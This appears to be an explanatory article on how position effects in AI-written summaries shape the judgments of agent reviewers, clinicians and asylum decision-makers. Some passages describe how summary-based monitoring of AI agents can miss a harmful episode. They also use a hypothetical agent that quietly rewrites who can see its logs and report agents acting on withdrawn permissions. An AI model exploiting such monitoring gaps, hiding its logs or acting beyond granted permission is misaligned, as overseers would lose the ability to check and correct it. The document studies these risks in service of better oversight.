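# Serial position effects in AI summaries given to human overseers

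## How a long record reaches an overseer through a summary

A serial position effect is a difference in how well people remember an item, or how much weight they give it, depending on where it appears in a sequence. The classic experiments used lists of words. The effect now also matters in practice because overseers increasingly read a language model's summary of a record that is too long to read in full. An overseer is someone who must judge or act on a record, such as a reviewer of AI agents, a judge, an auditor or a clinician. The record is the full source material, such as a transcript, a case file or a log.

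The order of material can affect an overseer's judgment at two points. The model may draw more on some parts of the record because of their position, and the overseer may then rely more on some parts of the summary because of their position there. Strictly defined, an order effect is a change in a judgment or output caused only by the order in which the same material appears.

### Why overseers read summaries

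AI agents are programs that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. They now leave records too long for any reviewer to read in full. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines a run in which an agent had to research and write a machine-learning paper. The main agent made about 554 tool calls, launched 79 sub-agents (agents that took over parts of the work) and received 57 messages from a human operator. The run generated almost 13 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), 89% of them from the sub-agents. A score for the finished paper would not show abandoned strategies, recoveries or any attempt to game the test, so evaluators want to see how the run unfolded.

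Transect is an open-source package developed largely at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. It numbers the agent's outputs as "turns" and lines up everything else by turn number. Language-model judges then divide the run into contiguous phases and label each one from a list of activities that the evaluators drew up beforehand. In the standard set-up, the judges receive short digests rather than whole turns, with excerpts of up to 300 characters from the agent's message and from its recorded reasoning. The digests come in batches of 40, together with the label of the preceding phase if there is one. A model then writes a headline and a short summary for each phase, and the reviewer can open the phase and follow links to the original turns.

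For the paper-writing run, the researchers used a closer reading, in which Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times. Each time, it saw the full text of the output and up to three neighbouring outputs on either side. Merging adjacent outputs with the same label produced 129 phases. All five labels agreed for 476 of the 580 outputs, which measures how stable the labels are. Pilditch and colleagues caution that stable labels can still be wrong and that agreement on labels does not validate the generated prose.

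Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, faced a different version of the problem in October 2024, when it released a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. A request to click a button on a website may be a software test, or it may belong to a click farm, a scheme that defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A reviewer can tell the two apart only by looking at the pattern across many requests. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes a two-stage method for doing this. A model first compresses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, into a few hundred tokens. It then condenses hundreds of these summaries, usually from a single user, into a report on that user's activity, with an assessment of possible harm and citations to representative interactions. A human reviewer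 reads the report first and, if they agree that it points to a violation, opens the cited interactions and a random sample of the others.

Anthropic's staff compared first-stage summaries with the originals and rated 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether harm had occurred. Those are good figures for a 2024 model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they do not show where in an interaction the missing material was. If the report on a user leaves out the harmful episode, the reviewer has no reason to open the account, and neither the citations nor the random sample can reveal it. Anthropic also ran separate classifiers, which may catch some of these cases.

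Hospitals reached the same point earlier. *Call me Dr Ishmael* (Patterson, Hekman and colleagues, 2024) counted the notes available to emergency physicians at a large US health system. The median chart grew from 5 notes in 2006 to 359 notes and 58,662 words in 2022, when nearly one chart in five was longer than *Moby-Dick*. Emergency physicians often take on three or more new patients an hour and have a few minutes at most to read each chart. They may want only a very short summary. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) studied AI and physician versions of the "one-liner", a single sentence that condenses a patient's history and present complaint.

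The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, uses a language model to summarise interview transcripts that can run to 50 pages or more. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), decision-makers with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than a comparison group, a saving of 32%. Specialists checked every summary in that pilot before use and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports, based on ministers' answers and freedom-of-information replies, that all asylum caseworkers have had the tool since April 2026. The group, which campaigns against the tool, says specialists checked 0.3% of summaries between April and July. Of the 203 summaries they checked, 139 passed and 45 failed, according to Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise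 Asylum Interviews* (2026).

The minister Alex Norris told Parliament in April 2026 that the summary is an aid and that decision-makers must still read all the evidence (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). Illingworth replies, persuasively, that the 23 minutes saved in the pilot were measured as time spent reviewing transcripts, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. The pilot found similar decision quality with and without the tool in a sample of cases. None of the 11 decision-makers interviewed felt that the summary had influenced them, but people are poor at noticing that kind of influence in themselves.

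### One item of evidence, from the record to the decision

Suppose that at turn 290 of a 580-turn run, an agent rewrites a file that controls who can see its logs, though nothing in its instructions called for this. The item's source position, meaning its place in the record, is turn 290. Whether the overseer acts on the item depends on a chain of steps, and the order of items can affect most of them.

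A model can summarize an item only if the item reaches it. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports comments from 10 physicians who tried a chart-summary tool at UC San Diego in 2024. The tool could handle only 8,192 tokens, input and output together, and one physician complained that the limit had cut the summary down to two notes. Newer models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens or more, which removes most of this problem for a single chart. An agent run of 13 million tokens still has to be split into pieces or condensed into digests. If software does that by keeping one end of the record and discarding the rest, an item's position alone determines whether the model sees it.

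Even when the item is in the input, the model may use it less because of its position. Researchers call this position bias, a tendency to use material according to its place in the input rather than its content. Its forms include primacy, where the earliest material has more influence, and recency, where the latest does; both terms also apply to people. In a third form, middle neglect, often called "lost in the middle", the model uses material in the middle less than material at either end. The log-permission change at turn 290 is where middle neglect would do the most damage, though how far current models still show it varies with the model and the task.

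The model then keeps the item or drops it. Coverage is how much of each part of the record appears in the summary. If the first fifth of a run contains ten events worth reporting and the summary mentions six, while the middle fifth also contains ten and the summary mentions one, coverage is 60% for the first part and 10% for the middle. These percentages depend heavily on which events count as worth reporting. The paper-writing agent spent a long opening stretch sorting out permissions and tools, and a summary would be better if it gave those turns one line. Uneven coverage is therefore a reason to look for position bias, but doesn't prove it.

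Summaries seem to leave out information more often than they state something false. In the free-text comments on 147 chart summaries, Kahl and colleagues counted 46 complaints of missing information and 5 of invented or incorrect information. The true gap is probably wider, since a physician can spot a false statement by checking it but can miss an omission without knowing the chart. Quality control does not always make up for this. Illingworth describes a Home Office marking form on which specialists score whether a summary left out the most important facts from the interview, but a poor score on that criterion cannot make the summary fail.

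If the model keeps an item, it must still put it into words, and the summary is faithful if the record supports each statement. One of the San Diego physicians found that a summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as "moderate" when a cardiology note described it as severe. Conversely, a summary can be faithful but have incomplete coverage, for example if every sentence is true but none mentions turn 290. Order can affect wording when a model interprets each stretch of the record in light of the one before. Transect's standard scanner passes the previous phase's label to the judges, and a turn that the judges leave out of their proposed phases inherits an earlier label. This is sensible because activities tend to continue, but a single odd act in the middle of a long debugging phase could end up labeled "debugging".

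The model also places the item somewhere in the summary, and this summary position may differ from the source position. A chronological summary keeps the log-permission change in the middle, while one that leads with the most serious finding moves it to the top. An experiment that varies only source position therefore cannot show what the overseer read first, and varying only summary position does not show how the item came to be placed there.

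Finally, the overseer reads the summary, weighs the item against everything else and decides, perhaps after going back to the record. Systems differ a great deal in how easy they make it to go back. Transect links its labels to source turns and Anthropic's usage reports cite particular interactions, but the summaries in the Home Office pilot had no references to the transcript, which the designers left out to keep the tool simple. Some decision-makers said they saved little time as a result. Links help an overseer check what the summary contains, but an item the model dropped has no link, so the overseer has to find it by browsing or sampling the record.

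### Remembering an item and weighing it

The phrase "serial position effect" comes from research on memory, and the best-known result is Bennet Murdock's from 1962. Simply Psychology's *Serial Position Effect (Glanzer & Cunitz, 1966)* describes his experiment, in which six groups of 15 to 19 people heard or saw lists of 10 to 40 words, at one or two seconds a word, and then recalled as many as they could in any order, a task called free recall. People recalled words from the start and the end of the list more often than words from the middle. The advantage for late words covered the last eight positions, even in lists of 40, and recall was level across the middle positions.

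Rundus and Atkinson, in *Rehearsal Processes in Free Recall*, offered an explanation after asking people to rehearse aloud while they studied a list. People rehearsed early words more than the others, and the more they rehearsed a word, the likelier they were to recall it. Late words did well because people had often rehearsed them just before the test.

Little of this transfers directly to an overseer. The lists were separate words that went by in seconds, and participants could not look back. A reviewer usually has the summary on the screen while deciding, and its sentences are connected. The pattern also depends on the memory task. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) notes that the curve is usually flatter in recognition, where people only judge whether they have seen an item before. Murdock's result is most relevant to an overseer who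 reads a summary, closes it and decides later from memory, as a busy emergency physician might.

An order effect in judgment does not require forgetting. Two reviewers might read the same ten statements about an agent, one with the log-permission change first and the other with it last. If both can recall all ten afterwards but the first reviewer rates the agent as more dangerous, order has changed how they weighed the evidence without affecting what they remembered. The first statement may have influenced how that reviewer understood the other nine. The belief-adjustment model, a psychological account of how people revise an opinion as they receive each new item, deals with this kind of effect.

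Letting the reviewer keep the summary open or search the record should help with forgetting, but it does not guarantee that the order of the statements won't affect how the reviewer weighs them.

### When order carries information

A summary should sometimes give a later entry more weight than an earlier one, such as when a patient stops a drug, a witness retracts a statement, or an operator cancels an instruction. Treating both entries alike in these cases would mislead the overseer.

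Agents that run for a long time often replace most of their history with their own summary and continue from that. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) gave agents synthetic office and coding tasks with a ledger of what each agent was allowed to do, and looked for summaries that included a permission the ledger and event log did not support. At step 1 of one task, Ben Mehta approved the renaming of an item, and at step 3 he withdrew his approval. The summary still listed him as approving it, subject to a condition. The agent that continued from this summary renamed the item in two of four runs, and in none of four when Chu replaced the sentence with neutral filler.

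Such errors were rare. In one set of fresh test tasks, two AI readers confirmed a false permission in 0.1% of the summaries from one small open model and 1.3% of those from another. Of the 42 confirmed cases that Chu traced across three sets of test runs, 18 followed a withdrawn approval and 21 followed a remark by someone who had no authority to approve anything. Chu did not vary the order of events, so the 18 cases may reflect primacy, with the early approval outlasting the later withdrawal, or only a model's failure to connect the two entries. Another copy of the agent read these summaries. A human overseer might have been more suspicious, or might have had no more reason than the agent to doubt the false permission.

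A researcher needs material whose order doesn't matter to separate an order effect from a correct response to order. For example, suppose an investigator happened to interview one witness on Monday and another on Tuesday. If swapping their statements changes the summary or the verdict, the change is an error. Swapping Mehta's approval and his withdrawal, however, changes the events themselves, because he now ends by approving, so a good summary should change too.

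Agent logs fall between these two cases. When sub-agents work in parallel, the log lists their outputs one after another, and Transect's reconstruction may place a sub-agent's activity after the event that launched it. Pilditch and colleagues warn that turn positions alone don't establish elapsed time or the exact order of events across agents. A later entry may well supersede an earlier one from the same agent, but the order of entries from different agents can simply reflect how the software wrote the file.

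## Three views of how much order matters

Researchers disagree about how much harm the order of material does. The inheritance view is that a model gives too much room to certain parts of its source and readers take on the imbalance. The small-bias view is that the model's share of the problem is small, or that earlier studies measured it badly. The task view, which comes from psychology, is that how much order matters depends mainly on how the reader has to give a judgment. These researchers wrote about summarisation, legal judgment, or retrieval (finding the passage that answers a question). None of them tested overseers reading AI summaries, so applying their views to overseers is an inference.

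### The inheritance view

A summary can mislead readers who weigh every sentence of it fairly, because the model has already chosen what to include. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, give the example of a product review that opens with praise and ends with criticism. If a model's summary dwells on the opening, a shopper gets a more positive picture of the product than the reviewer gave. In their tests, which used small models that are now old, summaries on average resembled the beginning of the source more than the middle or the end, and about one in twenty had a marked tilt. At that rate, a reviewer who reads 40 summaries a day would see about two such summaries, with nothing on the page to identify them.

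Order can also slant a summary's wording. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) had a model summarise three news articles with different stances on abortion. The summary was closer in meaning to whichever article the model read first, even though the prompt asked for a neutral overview that was fair to all sides. A separate measure of factual support showed no reliable effect of order, though Ma concedes that it is poor at detecting subtle shifts. Ma attributes the summary's closeness to the first article to the model borrowing that article's vocabulary and line of argument. If that is right, an overseer could get a slanted account from a summary even after checking every sentence against the record and finding no errors.

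Ma also argues that in a system of several agents, an imbalance in an early summary can affect every later step, because one model's summary becomes the next model's input. Transect and Anthropic's usage monitoring both build summaries in stages, so someone who holds this view should worry about them.

There is direct evidence that the summaries are skewed, but the claim that readers adopt the skew rests on older research into human judgment. Alessa and colleagues acknowledge that they assume readers respond to whatever a summary emphasises, and they still hope to run a user study. Ma says only that skewed framing could influence people.

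### The small-bias view

To find out which parts of a document a model used, researchers must trace each sentence of the summary back to its source. Many earlier studies did this by counting shared sequences of words. But a good summary rewords its source, so this method can miss the true source and match another passage by chance. Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues (2025), in *Not Lost After All*, compared the method with the choices of professional annotators and found that it attributed too little to the beginnings of documents and too much to the endings. They traced sentences by meaning instead, and conclude that some of the bias reported earlier may come from the way it was measured.

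They also argue that a summary should follow its source. A news article usually puts the main facts first, so it is appropriate for a model to draw heavily on the opening. On news articles and chat conversations, the models drew on later material somewhat more than human summarisers did. When Rahimi and colleagues joined two documents and then swapped their order, the models mostly chose sentences from the same parts of each document both times, as one would expect if they choose sentences for their content. They describe the patterns as rational adaptations to how people write.

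The swap did change how much the models took from each document, usually in favor of the one that came second, but the difference averaged less than one sentence. Rahimi and colleagues call such effects modest, which is reasonable for a news digest. In a six-line incident summary, though, one sentence could be the finding that determines the overseer's decision. The argument from document structure is also weaker for logs, because giving more weight to the opening suits news articles but creates a bias when the opening entries are no more important than the rest.

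Another argument for this view is that the problem is shrinking as models improve. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* that larger models are generally less sensitive to position, and that "thinking" models, which reason at length in writing before they answer, are nearly immune. Much of the gain seems to come from comparing conflicting documents and picking out the relevant ones. If this carries over to summaries, an organisation could avoid most of the position bias that the model introduces by paying for a thinking model.

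The result may not carry over to summaries. Li and colleagues tested multiple-choice questions and questions about a set of documents, where the question indicates what to look for. A model writing a summary has to select what to mention without that guidance. It might find the log-permission change at turn 290 when someone asks about permissions, yet leave it out of a general summary. When the models answered without thinking first, most still did somewhat worse if the answer was in a middle document.

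Finding a fact is also easier than weighing it. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) asked two models to rate guilt in simplified criminal cases and reversed the order of the incriminating and exonerating evidence. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, was less sensitive to the order than the older GPT-4o, but its ratings still shifted. This is evidence against the small-bias view for summaries that include a verdict, as Anthropic's usage reports do when they assess possible harm. It is weaker evidence about which items a model would keep.

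### The task view

Experiments on mock juries have long contradicted each other, with some finding primacy and others recency. People who hold the task view think much of the disagreement comes from how experimenters asked for a judgment. In step-by-step judgment, a person gives an opinion after the first item and revises it after each new one, while in end-of-sequence judgment, the person answers once, after taking in all the items.

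Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn built this distinction into their belief-adjustment model in 1992. For short, simple tasks, they predicted recency when people judge step by step and primacy when people judge only at the end. For complex tasks, they predicted recency either way. They reasoned that a large body of evidence is hard to keep in mind, so people fall back on updating item by item even when they have to answer only once.

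Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, tested this with a criminal case. People who judged the evidence piece by piece showed recency, but order made no reliable difference for those who judged each side's evidence as a whole. The case was complex by Hogarth and Einhorn's definition, so both groups should have shown recency. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that people who judge a body of evidence as a whole fit it into a story, which depends on how events caused one another and not on the order in which they were told. They acknowledge that their case may not have been demanding enough to make people fall back on updating item by item.

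Qiao and Lagnado's results support the task view's general claim that the reader's task can create an order effect or remove it. The view's exact forecasts are much less well supported. *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a meta-analysis concerned with intelligence analysts, concludes that its results undermine key assumptions of the belief-adjustment model. It points to other conditions that probably matter, including the volume of information, whether people must rely on recall, and whether they have to account for their conclusions. All of these vary between an emergency physician with two minutes and an auditor with a week.

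This view is the most practical of the three for an overseer's employer, because any organisation can decide when its reviewers enter a rating, while few can retrain a model.

### One incident record in two orders

The three views conflict in the following case. Suppose ten sub-agents worked in parallel on a company's servers overnight, and each left one entry in an incident record. Five entries suggest misuse, such as a sub-agent opening a folder unrelated to its task. The other five suggest an innocent explanation, such as a faulty setting that had exposed the folder to everyone. The entries are equally long and equally important, and the alarming ones come first only because of how the software wrote the file.

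A model summarises the record once in this forward order and once in reverse. Each summary has room for six of the ten entries and keeps the order of its input. One group of reviewers reads the forward summary and another reads the reversed one. Each reviewer rates the likelihood of misuse from 0 to 100. Since a model's output varies from run to run, a real experiment would need many summaries in each order.

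On the inheritance view, the forward summary might keep four alarming entries and two reassuring ones, and the reversed summary two alarming and four reassuring. The wording could also differ, with "unauthorised access" in one and "access through a faulty setting" in the other. People who read the forward summary should then be more worried. The view would be weakened if both summaries kept the same entries in much the same words. It would also be weakened if the summaries differed but the two groups gave the same ratings, because the readers would not have inherited the difference.

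Someone who holds the small-bias view would expect both summaries to keep nearly the same six entries, especially if a thinking model wrote them. The view does not cover how readers respond, so a gap between the groups would not refute it if the summaries had the same content. If a thinking model regularly changed two or three of its six entries when the order changed, that would be strong evidence against the view. The usual defence is that the model is following the document's structure, but this would not help much here because this file's structure is meaningless.

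On the task view, the effect of order depends on how reviewers give their ratings. If they enter a rating after every sentence, the forward group reads the reassuring entries last and should end up less worried than the other group, the opposite of what the inheritance view implies. If they read everything and rate once, Qiao and Lagnado's results suggest no gap between the groups, while Hogarth and Einhorn's model predicts primacy if six sentences count as a simple task and recency if they count as a complex one. A summary might also turn a complex task into a simple one and so change the direction of the effect. If the gap kept the same size and direction however reviewers gave their ratings, that would be evidence against the task view.

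Some results would fit more than one view. If reviewers rate only once and the forward group is more worried, the cause could be the entries the model kept or the order in which people read them. Researchers could tell these causes apart by listing the entries in each summary and by showing further groups the same six sentences in both orders. Equal ratings would also be ambiguous, because a model's bias towards the opening and a reader's bias towards the ending could cancel out.

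The test can also miss omissions from the middle of the list. Reversing ten entries swaps the fifth and sixth, so both stay in the middle, and a model that neglects the middle could drop them from both summaries. A third order, with entries six to ten followed by one to five, would move them to the ends and expose the problem.

### The questions that divide the views

- **Does a current model still choose by position when every entry matters equally?** Tests in which a model answers questions cannot settle this. It takes summaries of records whose important entries researchers have listed in advance.
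- **What should researchers compare a summary with?** Rahimi and colleagues use summaries by people. If people also lean towards the opening, a model could match them and share the fault.
- **Does order affect the model's own assessment as well as its selection?** *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) includes a direct test, which compares a model's stated belief when a strong piece of evidence comes first with its belief when the same piece comes later.
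- **Do readers take on a summary's imbalance?** An experienced reviewer might discount a one-sided summary or open the record. A reviewer with no time, or no links to the source, has less chance to correct it.
- **Which kind of judgment does oversight involve?** Someone who approves an agent's actions one at a time judges step by step. An auditor who reads a finished report is closer to judging at the end, unless a form asks for a score after each section.
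- **Does order change what people decide, or only how sure they feel?** In *Law and order effects* (Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, 2022), later evidence had more influence on law students' ratings of guilt, but order did not affect how often they convicted. An overseer who must either stop an agent or let it run might likewise make the same choice in both orders.
- **When both the model and the reader are biased, do the two effects push the same way?** Even a small tilt in the summary could matter if the reader adds to it, and a large one might do little harm if the reader leans the other way.

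## Whether current models still neglect parts of a long input

The best-known evidence that models neglect the middle of a long input comes from *Lost in the Middle* (2023). Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer. In the 20-document version, they placed that document first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last and changed nothing else, so any difference in accuracy had to come from its position. Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, highest when the answer was near the beginning or end and lower in between. Li and colleagues, who have since repeated the test on newer models, report that GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points when the answer was in the middle.

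*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) argues that a model may still need what is in the middle of a long input, even if it uses that part less reliably. The paper therefore rejects some researchers' inference from the U-shaped curve that the middle is the right part to cut.

GPT-3.5 is now several generations old. In most tests of its successors, the model answers a question or solves a problem, so the results apply most directly to an overseer who uses a model to query a record, for example by asking whether an agent changed its log permissions.

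### Small gaps when the evidence moves

Li and colleagues ran the 20-document test on eight models. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, has 1.7 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training), and DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion. The researchers used 500 questions in each of four languages and drew the other 19 documents at random from the same dataset. They measured position bias by placing the answer at five positions and subtracting the worst accuracy from the best. A model that scores 70% with the answer first, its best position, and 66% with it in the middle, its worst, has a gap of 4 points.

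These are the gaps, in percentage points, for seven of the models when they answered without thinking first:

| Model | English | Spanish | Chinese | Arabic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
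| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

GPT-5.2's gap of 2.1 points in English amounts to about ten questions out of 500. It may not reflect any position bias, because the best score minus the worst can never be negative, so chance alone pushes it above zero. If rearranging the documents changed the result on one question in ten between any two positions purely by chance, a model with no position bias would still have an average gap of about 2.3 points on 500 questions. Most of the models still had a U-shaped curve, which is better evidence that some bias remains, because chance would be unlikely to produce that shape so often.

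The table supports a narrower claim about model size than Li and colleagues make. The smallest model clearly has the largest gaps. Among the larger models, size explains little, since DeepSeek-V4 has the same average gap as Qwen3-8B, which is 200 times smaller.

For this test, the finding that thinking models are nearly immune to position effects comes from only two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Both had more even accuracy across positions with thinking on, but two models from one developer are a narrow basis for a claim about thinking models in general. The evidence for why thinking helps comes from 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with it. About two thirds of these improvements came from better handling of conflicting or relevant documents, and the rest had no clear explanation. This may explain why thinking raises accuracy, but it does not show why accuracy becomes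 more even.

### Large drops when the task moves

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, found much larger effects with a test they call Context Rot Evaluation. They placed a school maths problem either in the middle of a long stretch of other text or at the end, just before the model's response. The model did not need this filler text to solve the problem. The filler was either similar maths problems with worked solutions, similar problems without answers, or unrelated encyclopedia and news prose. The inputs were about 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens long, and each of nine models attempted 50 problems per condition.

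The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the problem moved from the end to the middle of the longest inputs. The results for neutral prose cover only the five older models.

| Model | Worked solutions | Unanswered problems | Neutral prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | −94 | −88 | −32 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | −88 | −94 | +2 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | −34 | −48 | −14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 0 | −22 | −2 |
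| Kimi k2.5 | −6 | −36 | −2 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro (newer) | −32 | −54 | |
| GLM-5.1 (newer) | +2 | −50 | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (newer) | −4 | −18 | |
| Kimi-K2.6 (newer) | +2 | −34 | |

When the filler was worked solutions, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems at the end and 8% in the middle, a drop of 88 points, compared with 12 points in the shortest inputs. Three of the four newer models lost almost nothing with this filler. But when the filler was unanswered problems, all four did worse in the middle at every length, by 16 to 56 points. Three of the four were thinking models, so thinking did not prevent the drop here.

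The wrong answers suggest that the models were often solving, or copying, the wrong problem. In the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the correct answer to one of the filler problems. For problems at the end, the figure was 22%, and most of those matches were coincidence because the answers were small whole numbers. In short inputs with worked solutions, every wrong answer that Qwen 2.5-7B gave to a problem in the middle was the answer to the last worked problem.

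Zhang and colleagues also tried repeating the target problem. In the shortest inputs, adding a copy at the end brought all nine models to within 4 points of the accuracy they normally reach when the problem is at the end. Putting both copies in the middle raised MiMo-v2-Flash's accuracy from 22% to 70% but left Qwen 2.5-7B's at 4%. Adding a copy at the end helped less in the longest inputs, where two of the four models tested remained 10 and 12 points short. They do not recommend repetition as a remedy because it makes the problem both more recent and more prominent.

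### Why the two studies disagree

Differences between models cannot be the main reason for the conflicting results, because both studies tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With thinking on, its accuracy was nearly even across positions in the 20-document test but fell by 32 points among unanswered maths problems in the shortest inputs.

A more important difference is that Zhang and colleagues moved the task itself, whereas the 20-document test moves only the evidence and always puts the question after the documents. When unanswered problems surround the task, the input ends with a different problem that also seems to call for an answer. Zhang and colleagues concede that what they call positional sensitivity may be interference from similar questions. Oversight software can avoid much of this risk by keeping its own instruction outside the record, after the last entry. The risk returns if the record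 is full of other instructions, as an agent transcript often is.

The filler matters as much. Li and colleagues used randomly chosen documents, most of which probably had little to do with the question. When Zhang and colleagues used unrelated prose, three of their five older models stayed within 4 points at every length. The two studies therefore roughly agree when the surrounding text does not resemble the target. A transcript with hundreds of similar commands and file edits is more like the maths filler, which is a good reason not to rely on the 20-document results alone.

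The disagreement doesn't seem to arise because reasoning is harder than finding a fact. The models in the maths test usually solved more than 90% of the problems placed at the end, so the reasoning was seldom too hard for them. They seem to have had trouble picking out the right problem, which is closer to retrieval. In a smaller check with multiple-choice science questions, all nine models did worse on questions in the middle, by 6 to 40 points, though only Qwen 2.5-7B's drop met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance.

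Longer inputs make the problem worse in some cases but not in others. The drop for MiMo-v2-Flash grew steeply as more worked solutions were added. Among unanswered problems, its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, had its largest drop in the shortest inputs. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) describes a small test, with 40 questions from Liu's data, in which increasing the number of documents from 10 to 30 barely changed accuracy when the answer was in the first document.

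The maths results are also imprecise because, with only 50 problems, an accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. When Zhang and colleagues repeated one condition with a different random seed, DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy in the middle of the input rose from 76% to 90%, so its 22-point drop may be a considerable overestimate. But sampling error cannot explain MiMo-V2.5-Pro's fall from 100% to 44% in the shortest inputs.

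Zhang and colleagues also never put the problem at the beginning, so they cannot tell neglect of the middle from a recency effect. A model that favours the end of the input would produce the same drop.

The layout of the prompt can change how accuracy varies with the answer's position. In *Mixing Matters*, Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026) moved an answer through ten documents. They measured primacy as accuracy at the start minus accuracy in the middle, and recency as accuracy at the end minus accuracy in the middle. Both measures can be negative, so chance does not inflate them as it inflates the gap between the best and worst positions. Over 800 questions, Pythia, a small open model, had a primacy effect of 5.2 points (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 7.2) and a recency effect of 7.5 points.

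On 200 of the questions, a different prompt template cut Pythia's primacy effect from 7.0 points to 0.5. Another small model had no primacy effect, but asking the question both before and after the documents created one of 10.3 points. Both models are older, and stronger ones may be less sensitive to the prompt. Even so, a position curve measured with one prompt may not hold for the prompt in an overseer's software.

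### Longer and more realistic inputs

Real documents make a more natural test, but isolating the effect of position is harder in them. *MGAL* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on United Nations reports of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six languages. Accuracy on short factual questions was lowest when the answer was in the middle of the report, and the models were also worst at reconstructing a missing paragraph from the middle. But when they had to choose a missing sentence from a list, most models did best in the middle.

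The researchers suggest that the result for missing sentences arose because sentences in the middle contain concrete names and facts that are easy to match with the neighbouring text, while opening and closing sentences resemble one another. They do not take it as a sign that models read the middle well. A weakness of the design is that different positions held different sentences, so the difficulty of the material varied with position.

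One of their experiments did control for this, by moving the instruction and the answer options without moving the gaps in the text. Accuracy improved near the instruction and got worse further away. An overseer who asks a question at the end of a long transcript may therefore get better answers about its last part than about its opening, at least from models of that generation.

Agents can make less use of evidence as more material builds up after it. *TAEC* (2026) examines an agent running on Gemini-3.5-Flash that searched for document pages and kept everything it retrieved in its input. When the right page was in the first five results, the agent answered 96.0% of questions correctly if it stopped after one search and 39.2% if it made nine or more. Much of that difference may arise because agents search longer on harder questions. In a controlled test on a related agent, which better isolates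 the effect of length, adding 32,000 tokens of neutral text to the same questions and pages lowered accuracy by 5.2 points.

### Training that reduces middle neglect

Developers can train away much of a model's neglect of the middle of a long input. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed Hunyuan-A13B, a Tencent model with 80 billion parameters, as it trained on a further 200 billion tokens. Three quarters of the material was documents longer than 32,000 tokens. At intervals, the researchers ran a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which they hid a sentence at various depths in a long text. They measured the model's perplexity on the correct answer, which is higher when the model assigns the right words a lower probability.

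Before the extra training, perplexity was especially high when the sentence was 30% to 80% of the way through inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens. The training substantially reduced this excess. The usual pass-or-fail needle score was almost perfect after 20 billion tokens of training, but perplexity kept improving until about 150 billion. A model can therefore get a perfect needle score and still have some weakness in the middle of its input.

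Much less training can also help if the examples are well chosen. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LONGCRAFTER*, trained two small models on 2,000 long examples whose answers located and quoted the evidence for each step. Both models then found the right document among 20 almost every time, at all five positions tested. When the same models were instead trained on the same number of examples from other datasets, they did worse the later the evidence appeared, with accuracy falling to about 40% in the worst case.

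That decline towards the end differs from the U-shaped curve that Liu and colleagues found. Position bias evidently depends on a model's training data, so an overseer cannot assume that models always handle the middle worst. Yuan and colleagues' results do not show how much of the improvement came from quoting evidence. Removing the quotations from the training data lowered average benchmark scores by 4 to 5 points, but that comparison did not break the scores down by position.

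### The strongest models of late 2026

Developers' headline results are usually little help in determining whether current models still neglect parts of a long input. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues checked the main results tables for four flagship models, from DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Moonshot and Zhipu, and found none of the seven families of long-input tests they were looking for.

OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes a demanding long-input test called MRCR v2. The model receives a long conversation in which a user makes the same request several times, and it must reproduce one particular response. In the version with eight identical requests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100.0% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on inputs of up to a million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%.

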